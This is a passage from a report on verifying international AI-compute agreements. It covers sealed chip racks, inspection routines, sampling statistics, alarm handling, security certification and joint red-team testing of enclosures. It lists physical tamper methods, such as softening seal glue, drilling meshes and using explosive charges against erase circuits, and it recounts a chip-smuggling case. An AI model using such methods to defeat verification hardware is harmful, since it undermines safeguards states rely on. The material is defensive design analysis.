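A veto can make the delay much longer. If the flaw lets the Verifier read the Prover's traffic, the Prover will want the fix at once, but the Verifier could say its reviewers need another month. That may be true, or the Verifier's intelligence service may be using the flaw. The Prover would have a reason to delay if the flaw let it hide traffic.

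If the rack has to stop until both sides agree, either side can keep it switched off by refusing to agree. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million and a working life of five years, each idle week wastes about $15,000 per rack, or $3.4 million for 223 racks. If the rack keeps running, the side exposed by the flaw bears the risk.

The agreement could instead let each side protect itself without the other's consent. The Prover could pause the rack whenever its secrets were at risk, and the Verifier wouldn't treat the pause as a violation. The Verifier could declare that reports from an unpatched gateway no longer counted as evidence and ask for an early inspection. Neither side would have to run code it hadn't approved.

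The two sides could also prepare a reduced version of the gateway program that accepts only the simplest kinds of traffic. Both would review and sign it before closing the shell, so either could switch to it later without a new approval. This wouldn't help if the flaw was in code that both versions shared. The Verifier could also use the switch to slow the Prover's work, so the agreement should limit the switch to perhaps two weeks. After that, the gateway would return to the full program unless neutral experts confirmed that the flaw was real.

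## Inspecting, sealing and maintaining many enclosures

Two teams of engineers can spend weeks on one rack, but a large AI programme has thousands of racks. Suppose a state has 10,000 enclosed racks of 72 chips each, or 720,000 chips. The two sides then need a routine that ordinary inspectors can follow, and must decide which checks to make on every rack and which on a random sample.

States could start inspecting at once. Scher and Thiergart point out that access to a building can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The most thorough kind of audit, which adds destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet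 feasible.

### From first inspection to retirement

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at the beginning. Afterwards they would return if the Prover wanted to change or repair something, if a rack came up in a random draw, or if the Verifier demanded a challenge inspection. The agreement has to limit these challenges, because a Verifier could demand one to look at something unrelated. For a rack like the one in the specification, the sequence could be:

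1. Joint inspection. At the joint testing facility, engineers from both sides check the gateway and the small box that will hold the signing key. Nobody works on either one alone.
2. Witnessed sealing. They close the box together. Each side attaches a seal of its own and photographs both seals.
3. Recorded identity. A shared register lists each unit's serial number, public key and physical fingerprint. Harack and colleagues think that glitter glued to the hardware and photographed might do for a register that changes rarely.
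4. Transport. Staff from both sides travel with the units.
5. Installation. At the Prover's site, the teams repeat the identity checks and compare the whole rack with its parts list. They close the shell, take a reference measurement for the radio sensors and seal the doors.
6. Monitoring. Sensors, cameras and regular signed messages cover the time between visits. The hardware also logs every loss of power, and Aarne and Petrie would make the owner explain each gap at the next inspection.
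7. Repair. Both sides open the shell, replace the failed part and close the shell again.
8. Reinspection. After a repair, an unexplained silence or a random draw, the teams repeat the relevant installation checks.
9. Retirement. Both sides watch the keys being erased, strike the unit off the register and see that nobody can put its parts back into secret use.

A register that relies on serial numbers alone is unreliable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during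 an inspection.

An inspector who only read the labels would have counted the dummy servers as real. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of company staff against a list sent in advance, looking for disturbed stickers and testing whether the machines work. A better test is to make each chip sign a random number with its own key, which a dummy can't do. Power readings also help, because a rack of dummies wouldn't draw 86 kilowatts, but electric heaters could be used to fake that reading.

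Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests for exported chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a place such as the nearest US embassy, to show that it was still in the country. This could work for chips in a warehouse, but it doesn't suit chips in an enclosure because the owner would have to break the seal to comply.

### Watching the doors at Votkinsk

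Inspectors who can't see everything inside a site can still check what goes in and out. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025) lists what they need: a defined perimeter, a choice of entrances to watch, and sensors at those entrances. Inspectors can watch continuously or only for agreed periods.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) is the best precedent. Each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets went to Magna in Utah. The Soviet inspectors began work on 5 July 1988, about five weeks after the treaty took effect.

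The Americans had the harder job, because the Votkinsk plant had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. They used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the two apart. FAS says the machine examined only missiles above a certain length and measured the length and diameter of the second stage.

The treaty had authorised CargoScan, but getting it to work took almost two years. Soviet engineers laid the foundation for its building in the treaty's first year. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that revised the equipment and procedures at both plants. The Soviets still had concerns about the machine, which FAS reports were settled through technical and operational changes. By the end of March 1990, the Americans were scanning railcars. Such disputes went to a standing body, the Special Verification Commission, which had met in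 Geneva since June 1988. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes a 13-year American mission at Votkinsk, later extended because of a treaty on long-range missiles.

An AI agreement could copy the resident inspectors, the narrow question and the standing commission. The number of inspectors would be manageable. At 223 racks per site, 10,000 racks would fill about 45 sites, and 30 inspectors at each site would total 1,350 people.

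The sensors are harder to copy. A missile stage is metres long, while a transmitter or a storage drive fits in a pocket. A portal would therefore be good at stopping whole racks from leaving, or undeclared ones from arriving, but much worse at catching a small implant. Jennings, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, report that earlier research on arms control portals dealt only with radiation detectors. AI chips are not radioactive, so portals for them would have to use scales and X-ray machines instead. Jennings and colleagues warn that more capable portals need their own protection against tampering, and information barriers so that they don't reveal too much, which means both sides would have to check the portals as well.

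### How many racks to inspect

Suppose the Prover has altered a fraction *f* of its racks, and a thorough inspection of an altered rack finds the alteration with probability *d*. Then *n* random inspections find at least one alteration with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If 1% of the 10,000 racks are altered and inspectors never miss an alteration, 299 inspections give a 95% chance of catching the Prover. If inspectors miss half of the alterations, they need 598 for the same chance. The formula behind these numbers works when the sample is a small part of the total. At a single site with 223 racks, two of them altered, inspectors who never miss an alteration would have to examine 173 racks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack.

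The table shows how often 299 inspections among the 10,000 racks would catch different violations.

| Violation | Racks altered | Perfect inspections | Inspections that miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one model out of the enclosures | 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Running a forbidden model on a small scale | 10 | 26% | 14% |
| A training run like DeepSeek's V3 | 29 | 58% | 35% |
| Altering 1% of the racks | 100 | 95% | 78% |
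| A training run like Meta's largest Llama 3 | 223 | 99.9% | 97% |

Sampling therefore suits limits on large training runs, but is close to useless when a violation requires only one altered rack. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered rack among 10,000, inspectors who never miss an alteration would have to examine 9,500. If they miss half of the alterations, even inspecting every rack once gives them only a 50% chance.

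Repeating the random inspections makes inspectors more likely to find an alteration that stays in place. With 299 new random inspections every eight weeks, inspectors who never miss an alteration in a rack they check have about an 18% chance of finding a single altered rack within a year, and a 63% chance within five years. But someone who wants to steal a model may need the rack for only a few days, and could finish before the next round of inspections.

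Whistleblowing has a similar limitation. Baker and colleagues note that programmes to encourage it depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and altering one rack takes few people. If a single altered rack is a threat, every rack needs protection, such as sensors, seals and random recomputation of outputs. Inspectors could check all the seals every eight weeks and thoroughly inspect only the random sample. At an hour per rack, one pair of inspectors at each site, with a member from each side, could check the site's 223 racks in under eight weeks.

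Both sides should contribute to the random numbers that select the racks, so that neither can predict the selection. The Prover should learn which racks were selected only when the inspectors are at the site. If the Prover can put an original part back in a day, two days' notice is enough to defeat the inspection.

The draw also covers only racks on the register. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because of its early reliance on routine inspections of facilities.

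### Ten alarms a month

If each rack has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, 10,000 racks produce about ten false alarms a month. This assumption is optimistic because it amounts to one false alarm per rack every 83 years, whereas the tuned radio prototype, measuring once a minute, would produce about 35 a day.

Suppose there is also one real break-in a year. Then about 120 of the year's 121 alarms are false, and a guard who ignored them all would be right 99% of the time. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides on protecting research reactors, *PPS Design* (2025), define the chance of detection as the chance a sensor raises an alarm multiplied by the chance somebody assesses it correctly. If a sensor responds to 95% of break-ins but the guards recognise only half of the real alarms, the system detects fewer than half of the break-ins.

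The enclosure can make an alarm impossible to ignore. Under the specification, an intrusion alarm erases the signing key, so the rack can't produce valid reports until both sides have dealt with the cause. The Prover wants its rack back and the Verifier wants an explanation. Nobody on duty should be able to close the case alone. The two sides could handle an alarm as follows:

1. Within an hour, they compare it with the other sensors and the camera recordings.
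2. Within a day, an inspector directs the Prover's staff by live video, telling them where to point the camera and asking them to hold up a code.
3. Within a week, a joint team visits, looks for damage and replaces any faulty sensor.
4. If the team can't find a cause, it opens the shell and repeats the installation checks before anyone installs a new key.

The video call can show which visits are urgent, but it can't replace them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a false live feed, and a Prover with 720,000 AI chips has ample computing power to try this.

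Old alarms are worth studying too. If false alarms average ten a month, chance alone would produce 20 or more in a month only about once in 24 years, and fewer than one rack a year would have two false alarms. A sudden burst or a repeat alarm therefore deserves a thorough inspection, even if each alarm seemed to have an innocent cause. An earthquake could also cause a burst, but both sides would know about it.

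Staff also need practice responding to break-ins. A joint team could stage five unannounced break-ins a month, so that a third of all alarms came from a person at the enclosure wall. A few racks would lose some working time, but guards would have a good reason to investigate every alarm, and both sides would learn how often the guards judged them correctly.

Both sides should have to approve making the sensors less sensitive, even after a month with many false alarms. A Prover planning a break-in could first cause weeks of false alarms in the hope of getting the sensitivity lowered.

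Some alarms will remain unexplained. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a useful rule for hardware that nobody can check well enough. The owner must switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices continually confirm that it stays off. Confirming that a rack is off is much easier than verifying what a running rack is doing. Because a Verifier could use the rule to keep racks idle, the agreement should set a date by which neutral experts decide each case.

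### When a chip stops answering

Devices send signed replies, called liveness pings, every few seconds. The pings stop if somebody removes a device or cuts its power, but also if a chip fails.

Published chip failure rates differ widely, and neither of the two given here comes from a 72-chip rack. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study by Cui and colleagues of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. That rate is uncertain because it amounts to only about five chips a year. The hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 training run correspond to about 15% of chips a year, although not every fault led to a replacement.

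| | At 0.45% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failed chips per rack between eight-week visits | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Failed chips across 10,000 racks | 9 a day | 300 a day |

Even at the lower rate, about 270 chips would go silent each month, compared with only ten sensor alarms. If inspectors had to investigate every silent chip, they would soon stop taking silent chips seriously. The strict checks should therefore apply only to the gateway, the signing processor and the sensors. When an AI chip goes silent and all of these keep responding, the chip has probably failed, and the two sides can log it and wait for the next visit. If the signing processor goes silent, they should treat it as an alarm.

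The Prover could also report a working chip as dead and use it for hidden work. Harack and colleagues suggest that the rack's own hardware might prove that a dead chip is off. A single chip at full load draws less than 2% of the power that all 72 can draw, so its use could easily go unnoticed in an average power reading for the whole rack. A separate meter on each tray of four chips would make it harder to hide.

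A hidden container must come back for inspection if it stays out of contact too long, and the time limit depends on the enclosure. If a break-in takes ten weeks of undisturbed work and the sensors keep recording on battery power, an hour's outage gives an attacker very little. With a ten-second limit, inspectors would have to go out for ordinary network faults.

### Repairs

During a repair, the shell is open and people with tools have a good reason to be there. Harack and colleagues propose that the Verifier's inspectors oversee the work, and say that how much this would slow repairs still needs study.

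Both teams would check their tools in and out, take the replacement from the spares they guard together and confirm its identity. After fitting it, they would inspect everything else within reach, close the shell, attach new seals and install a new signing key. They would also take a new reference measurement for the radio sensors, which can't detect anything added before that measurement.

Opening racks less often therefore gives people fewer opportunities to tamper with them. Suppose somebody adds a device unnoticed in one of every 10,000 openings. If the teams open every rack every eight weeks, there are 65,000 openings and six or seven altered racks a year. If they open a rack only to replace a failed chip, and the lower failure rate is right, there are about 3,200 openings a year and one altered rack every three years.

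At the higher rate, about four racks in five would have a failed chip at each visit, so waiting for failures would save little. The owner could still leave the shell closed until several chips had failed. Switches and coolant pipes fail too, so the two sides should measure failure rates on racks like their own before they set a schedule.

The lower rate would also make containerised data centres more practical than they would be at the Llama 3 rate. A container with four racks would lose only one or two chips a year. With some spare capacity, which Harack and colleagues recommend, it could go a long time without returning to the joint facility, unless something other than a chip broke.

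The disposal of failed chips also needs to be witnessed, because the Prover could otherwise report healthy chips as dead and keep them. If one in ten of its "dead" chips still worked, it would gain more than four racks' worth of chips a year at the lower failure rate and about 150 racks' worth at the higher one. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The Prover may not want storage drives to leave the site, in which case both sides can watch them being shredded there.

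### Whose territory

The country that hosts the hardware has a permanent advantage. According to Harack and colleagues, the host can decide which people and equipment enter the building, monitor signals coming out of it, and seize it by force. Foreign guards, like those at an embassy, would make a seizure more conspicuous but could not prevent it.

This matters a great deal for the computers that run the Verifier's tests on the Prover's data, and less for the 10,000 racks, which belong to the Prover and contain its own secrets. Wherever those computers are located, one side may have to send its secrets to a rival's country. Harack and colleagues would prefer a neutral, mutually verified data centre run by a third state or an international institution. Both rivals would check and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed.

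They think construction could start immediately. However, they know of no public solution for securing such a building against the strongest attackers, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A centre that only runs tests would be easier to protect than an ordinary data centre, because it might not need a network connection.

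States could also move some of their AI development to neutral centres. The tests could then run on machines in the same building, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. States would also have more to lose by leaving the agreement. If two rivals each kept 30% of their chips in neutral centres, whichever one left could expect to keep only 70% of its chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that the rivals raise this share gradually and in step.

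The neutral host could seize hardware too. Harack and colleagues argue that a centre used only for verification would give its host little power, especially if several such centres existed in different countries. This is plausible for a small testing centre, but much less convincing for a building full of the chips that two great powers use to develop their models.

### Seizure, exit and the right to erase

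A Prover that leaves the agreement keeps whatever is on its territory, and under the specification the chips in its racks will still work. If the Verifier can't accept this, the hardware needs some kind of lock. Harack and colleagues mention permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

A licence is a milder lock, because the chips stop only when their permission runs out. If the Prover issues the licences while the Verifier watches, the Prover can leave the agreement and keep using the chips. If the Verifier issues them, a Prover that leaves loses the use of its chips once the licences expire, but the Verifier could also stop the Prover's work during an unrelated crisis. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals might accept this if each could do the same to the other, as in nuclear deterrence. Cryptography could also divide the power to issue licences among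 several parties. Harack and colleagues also caution that a simple lock on a rack might be easy to remove, while one built into the chip could be extremely difficult to bypass.

Each side may also want the right to wipe, or even destroy, every device with memory in a neutral centre, because an intruder there could get hold of both the Prover's model and the Verifier's secret tests. But a Prover that expects to fail a test could use the same right to stop it. The agreement should therefore treat a test interrupted by a wipe as unfinished. The Verifier would still have the cryptographic commitments, so the Prover would have to send the same data again, if necessary to another centre. Destroying the machines would cause a much longer delay, so the right to do so should apply only when an attack is under way.

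On the Prover's territory, each side should be able to erase only its own secrets. The Verifier needs to be able to delete its tests and private keys if the Prover seizes the equipment that holds them. If it could also delete the Prover's models, it could use that ability to attack the Prover through every rack. The Prover can erase its own models at any time, but while it stays in the agreement, it must still produce the records that the Verifier asks for.

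## Testing an enclosure and deciding whether to accept it

The specification requires an enclosure that takes at least ten weeks to enter undetected, but nobody has yet shown that a real enclosure can meet this requirement. Both sides need evidence that theirs can before they close the first shell. Certificates can provide some of this evidence, and teams that try to break in can provide more.

### What a certificate covers

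The best-known standard for tamper-resistant hardware is FIPS 140, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies to modules that store encryption keys, such as the small box inside the rack's shell. Utimaco (2021), which makes such modules, summarises the four levels of an older version, FIPS 140-2. Level 1 requires only production-grade equipment, and level 2 adds locks or tamper evidence. At level 3, opening a cover or door must trigger a response, and at level 4 the protection must surround the whole module. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, the current version, FIPS 140-3, also requires individually numbered seals at level 3 and protection against deliberately induced faults at level 4.

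The vendor has an accredited laboratory test the module, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates the result. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) limits the standard to sensitive but unclassified information and lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. The levels are qualitative, so even level 4 does not specify an attack time that could be compared with ten weeks. NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

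FIPS 140-3 follows the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), is the third, so a state that receives a certificate should ask which edition the laboratory used. It should also ask what the laboratory tested, because a certificate for the small box does not cover the shell, the gateway or the cables between them.

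### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying products, come closer to measuring how hard an attack is. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) contains the scoring tables for the European Union's version of the scheme, though this edition was not yet legally binding when it was published. Evaluators score the effort of devising an attack and the effort of repeating it on another unit from written instructions, then add the two scores to determine the grade.

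The table below applies these points to the small box that holds the signing key. Each cell gives the points for devising the attack, followed by those for repeating it. In the first two columns, the attacker drills through the mesh and reads the key. Devising this attack takes months, experts in several fields and three practice units, and repeating it takes one expert ten weeks. Both stages need custom-made equipment. In the last column, the evaluators have overlooked a gap beside a cable. A moderately skilled technician with ordinary tools needs a week and one practice unit to work out how to exploit the gap, and a day to repeat the attack.

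| Factor | Thief attacking the box in a bank | Prover attacking the box in its own building | Prover using the overlooked gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 7 | 5 + 7 | 2 + 2 |
| Expertise | 5 + 3 | 5 + 3 | 1 + 1 |
| Knowledge of the design | 3 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to units | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 1 + 2 |
| Opportunity | 0 + 5 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 47 | 39 | 15 |
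| Grade | High | High | Basic |

The Prover's attack scores eight points less than the thief's because the Prover already has the plans and nobody will interrupt it. The box still gets the top grade, which starts at 35 points. Any attack that takes more than a month (180 working hours by ENISA's count) gets the same points for time, so the score would not change if the Prover needed five years. The top grade means that an attack takes a lot of expertise, equipment and time, but a state can supply all three, so the grade is not evidence that a state would fail.

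Inspections could improve the result. ENISA treats an attack as unusable if it takes longer than the secret stays valuable. If the two sides visit every eight weeks and install a new signing key each time, a ten-week attack on the key counts as unusable. But the enclosure's security then depends on the visits, and the certificate would have to state this as a condition.

The last column describes the same box as the other two, but the box's grade falls from High to Basic once someone notices the gap. A grade therefore depends on how well the evaluators searched for easy attacks. The search can also miss whole categories of attack. ENISA's document leaves advice on rating software attacks and attacks on random number generators to later revisions.

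A certificate also does not settle whom to trust. The developer can challenge the evaluators' score, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides. A rival state has no part in this process. It could accept the certificate as one piece of evidence, but it would still be relying on a laboratory and a certification body that it did not choose.

### When certified products meet attackers

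In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge published attacks on two widely used, certified payment terminals. Most of the terminals' individual protections worked as intended, but they were combined poorly, and the sensors did not adequately protect the line that carried data from the customer's card. Someone with basic technical skills could tap this line and obtain card details and PINs. The researchers also criticised the incentives in certification, where the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and may prefer a lenient one.

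An evaluation of the rack could go wrong in the same way if separate laboratories tested the mesh, the gateway and the shell. Testers have to attack the assembled enclosure, including its cables, coolant pipes and repair procedures.

Seals have a poor record too. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 types of commercial and government seals. The team learned to defeat all of them with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and found that price was a poor guide to security. It thought small changes to the seals, or to how people used them, could greatly improve many of them. Seals with random features that inspectors record and compare should be harder to copy than simple ones, but a team like Johnston's should test the exact seals the two sides plan to use before they rely on them.

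Baker and colleagues give a more recent example from 2020, when a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. One expert told them that the security community had managed to break every hardware security module it had got hold of. This is one person's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the four level 4 devices for which Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break. Perhaps those devices are better, or perhaps few capable people have tried to break them, and only a serious attempt would settle the question.

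### A joint test programme

A failed attack is weaker evidence of an enclosure's security than it seems, because the attackers may have been unskilled, rushed or unlucky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, makes a similar criticism of a company that relied on red teams (people hired to attack a system to test it). It treats red-teaming as a way to gather evidence, and says the company should explain in advance why its protections should be sufficient. It also says that third-party involvement should not be optional. An enclosure likewise needs both the advance explanation and the third-party involvement.

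A joint programme could run as follows:

1. The two sides write down what the enclosure has to guarantee, why they expect it to succeed, and what result would count as a failure.
2. Every team gets the full plans and several spare units, and has at least a year to devise attacks.
3. Each team then gets a fresh, sealed unit, and the clock starts.
4. Other units run untouched, so that both sides can count false alarms.
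5. The designers fix what the teams found, and the teams attack the new version.

The clock should start only at the third step because the ten weeks in the specification are the time needed to carry out an attack. A Prover can spend years devising an attack on copies of the enclosure before it touches a real unit. A red team given ten weeks for the whole process would probably fail, and its failure would be little evidence of whether a state that had prepared in advance would also fail.

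ENISA lists many of the attacks worth trying, including softening the glue on a seal with hot air, scraping away resin by hand, cutting with water jets or lasers, and short-circuiting the connector of a mesh. Another uses a precisely aimed explosive charge to destroy the erasing circuit before it can respond.

#### Who attacks what

A state might hide a flaw that it could exploit, so each side should attack the guarantee that protects its own interests. The Verifier's team would play a cheating Prover and try to falsify reports. The Prover's team would play a spying Verifier and try to get data out of the shell or shut down the rack. Each side would be harmed if these attacks were used against it, so it would have a good reason to report any that worked.

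Even so, a team might want to keep its technique secret. It could prove that the technique works without explaining it. The other side seals a random number inside a unit, and the team reports the number and returns the unit apparently intact. If inspectors cannot find any damage, the enclosure has failed. Neither side would accept an enclosure that its rival can open unnoticed, though the designers would still have to guess what to fix.

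Outside teams would look for both kinds of flaw. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements* expects evaluators at testing laboratories to be able to read a chip's source code, write software to attack it and understand the manufacturer's development tools. A team testing an enclosure would also need people who can open seals and drill through meshes.

Chip companies don't provide a good model for testing enclosures. According to Baker and colleagues, hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. Companies that pay bounties rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues also heard of one laboratory that did about 90% of its red-teaming on open-source hardware, which is easier to study and whose makers are more willing to change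 it.

The two states could afford much larger bounties. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, 10,000 racks cost $40 billion. A bounty equal to the price of one rack would be forty times what companies usually offer, but only 0.01% of the price of the hardware it helps protect.

#### The pass mark

For known attacks, the two sides can set a statistical pass mark. If 59 independent attempts all fail, they can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. If one attempt succeeds, they need 93 attempts in total for the same confidence. They have to fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise a side that wants the enclosure to pass could keep adding attempts until the result looked good.

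Teams can easily make 59 attempts on a seal or a piece of mesh. Doing the same with complete racks would use $236 million of equipment, so most of the test racks should contain electric heaters instead of AI chips. A few would need real chips, because the chips' heat, vibration and radio noise affect the sensors.

This calculation doesn't work for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For these, the pass mark could be that no team gets into a fresh unit unnoticed within twenty weeks. The extra ten weeks allow for the possibility that a state has better people than the red teams.

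The two sides also need to set a maximum rate of false alarms. If 20 untouched racks run for six months without one, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2.5% per rack per month, which would allow up to about 250 false alarms a month across 10,000 racks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need almost 3,000 rack-months without a false alarm, or 100 racks running for two and a half years. They will probably have to accept the first enclosures before they have this evidence, and agree to review the decision as the evidence comes in.

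### When an enclosure falls short

Few designs will pass every test on the first attempt. When a design fails a test, the two sides have to decide whether to reject the enclosure, claim less for it or add other checks.

The parties should reject an enclosure if an attack defeats its main purpose and the designers cannot fix the flaw. For example, they should reject a small box that lets the Prover copy the signing key unnoticed. A shell with a hidden transmitter is useless to the Prover, no matter how well it records break-ins.

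It makes sense to claim less for an enclosure that is weaker than planned but still useful. If the best red team needs five weeks to get in, inspectors could come every four weeks, at twice the cost. If the shell reveals only one break-in in ten, a Prover that has to open 29 racks for a training run like DeepSeek's V3 would still have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. The agreement could therefore use such an enclosure to support a limit on large training runs, but not to prevent theft.

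The 95% figure assumes that each break-in has an independent chance of being detected. If the Prover has a technique that never leaves a trace, opening 29 racks is no riskier than opening one. The two sides therefore need to know why the shell failed to detect nine out of ten break-ins. The smaller claim is reasonable if the sensors were noisy, but neither claim is justified if one technique worked every time.

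The last option is to add checks that don't depend on the flawed part. Two published proposals show how far this can go.

### A system with no mutually trusted chips

In a working draft published by MIRI, Cankaya proposes a system for rivals who he assumes will never trust the same complex chip. He says that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Each side therefore relies on its own processors, as in the gateway that he and his colleagues designed, and treats the other side's as hostile even after inspecting them.

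The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple physical ones, such as the glass splitters, one-way data connections and the enclosures themselves. These control which data each processor receives.

Repeating the rack's computations requires powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully check. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted processor in charge of a fast untrusted chip. The processor sends the chip the inputs of a computation but withholds the result that the Prover reported, so a corrupted chip can't simply copy it. The processor then compares the chip's answer with the reported result.

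A cheating Prover would have to make the Verifier's devices produce believable records that pass later checks. It would also have to avoid detection every time, because the Verifier needs to catch it only once. Cankaya acknowledges that practice on a replica would weaken the Verifier's advantage.

Cankaya would use tamper-evident seals and physical unclonable functions but never rely on them alone. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware is free of tampering by a highly capable attacker. His system therefore needs continuous monitoring of:

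- everyone who enters or leaves the data centre, and the devices they touch;
- radio and sound from the servers;
- the cables of the monitoring devices;
- the outer perimeter.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals, and check who made each device. The system removes the need for a jointly trusted chip but still requires most of the guards, cameras and visits. That tradeoff is good for two states that can already inspect each other's sites, but it doesn't help an owner who has to keep the location of its hardware secret.

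Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants it ready in weeks or months, using existing technology. This is ambitious because basic questions remain open, including how to install and power the monitoring devices securely, how to send an alarm that neither side can suppress, and how to mass-produce a tamper-evident enclosure. The design also needs testing by red teams, and much of the draft consists of questions for experts.

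Cryptography might eventually replace the machines that repeat the computations. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce 3,000 proofs in four weeks, enough for a useful random sample. The method can't yet practically reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. The shell would also still be needed, because a proof about recorded work can't reveal work that bypassed the recorder.

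### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, three technical and three that rely on people. They call the six largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify an agreement by itself. Each still depends on some physical protection or access.

| Layer | What it provides | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | Cameras or other monitoring to stop attacks on the chips, and a way to check the factory's work |
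| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Tamper-evident boxes around the taps, with random inspections, and a secure place to analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw and other readings, to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing | The same protection for the sensors, and secure computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Regular meetings in person, so that the state cannot easily silence staff |
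| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Access to the right people |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | No access to the rack, but protection for sources |

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement like a room within a room for the secure computers. The Verifier supplies the machines and guards them in the inner room. The Prover controls the outer room, where it can block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave.

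The three layers that rely on people could start quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get round the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong argument for adding taps and sensors to existing machines instead.

The human layers may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have noticed a violation.

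Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which means dozens of racks or more at 72 chips per rack. The six layers could therefore compensate for a leaky shell when the agreement limits large training runs, but they would protect much less against theft.

### When one cause defeats several checks

If two independent checks each miss 10% of violations, together they miss only 1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause, such as a corrupt guard, defeats both. In the other 95%, they still miss 1% together. The total is

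0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0595

or about 6%. The table shows what happens with more checks of the same quality.

| Number of checks | Violations missed if the checks are independent | Violations missed if a common cause defeats all of them in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Going from two checks to six hardly helps. Keeping two checks but halving the common cause from 5% to 2.5% reduces the total to about 3.5%, which is lower than with six checks and a 5% common cause. The 5% is invented, and nobody has operated such enclosures long enough to estimate a real figure, but the two sides can still look for common causes and remove them.

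Some of the layers proposed above share weaknesses. The chips, taps and sensors in the six-layer scheme all sit in the Prover's building, where the same staff may have access to all three. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if a violation involves only a few loyal people. National intelligence probably shares the fewest weaknesses with the other layers, but its results are hard to show to anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a related criticism of designs that give all enforcement to one guarantee processor. A single processor is easier to protect, but all enforcement fails if it does.

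Cankaya's cross-checks also rely on the processors not sharing a flaw. Cankaya wants the processors' makers to use independently sourced parts and share as little code as possible. This makes the system harder to build, because different machines still have to produce identical results.

One red team should look only for single actions that defeat two checks at once. It could cut the power, send every device the wrong time, bribe a guard or replace a shared cable. If one of these works, fixing the weakness it exposed will usually be a better use of money than adding another sensor.

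### An acceptance checklist

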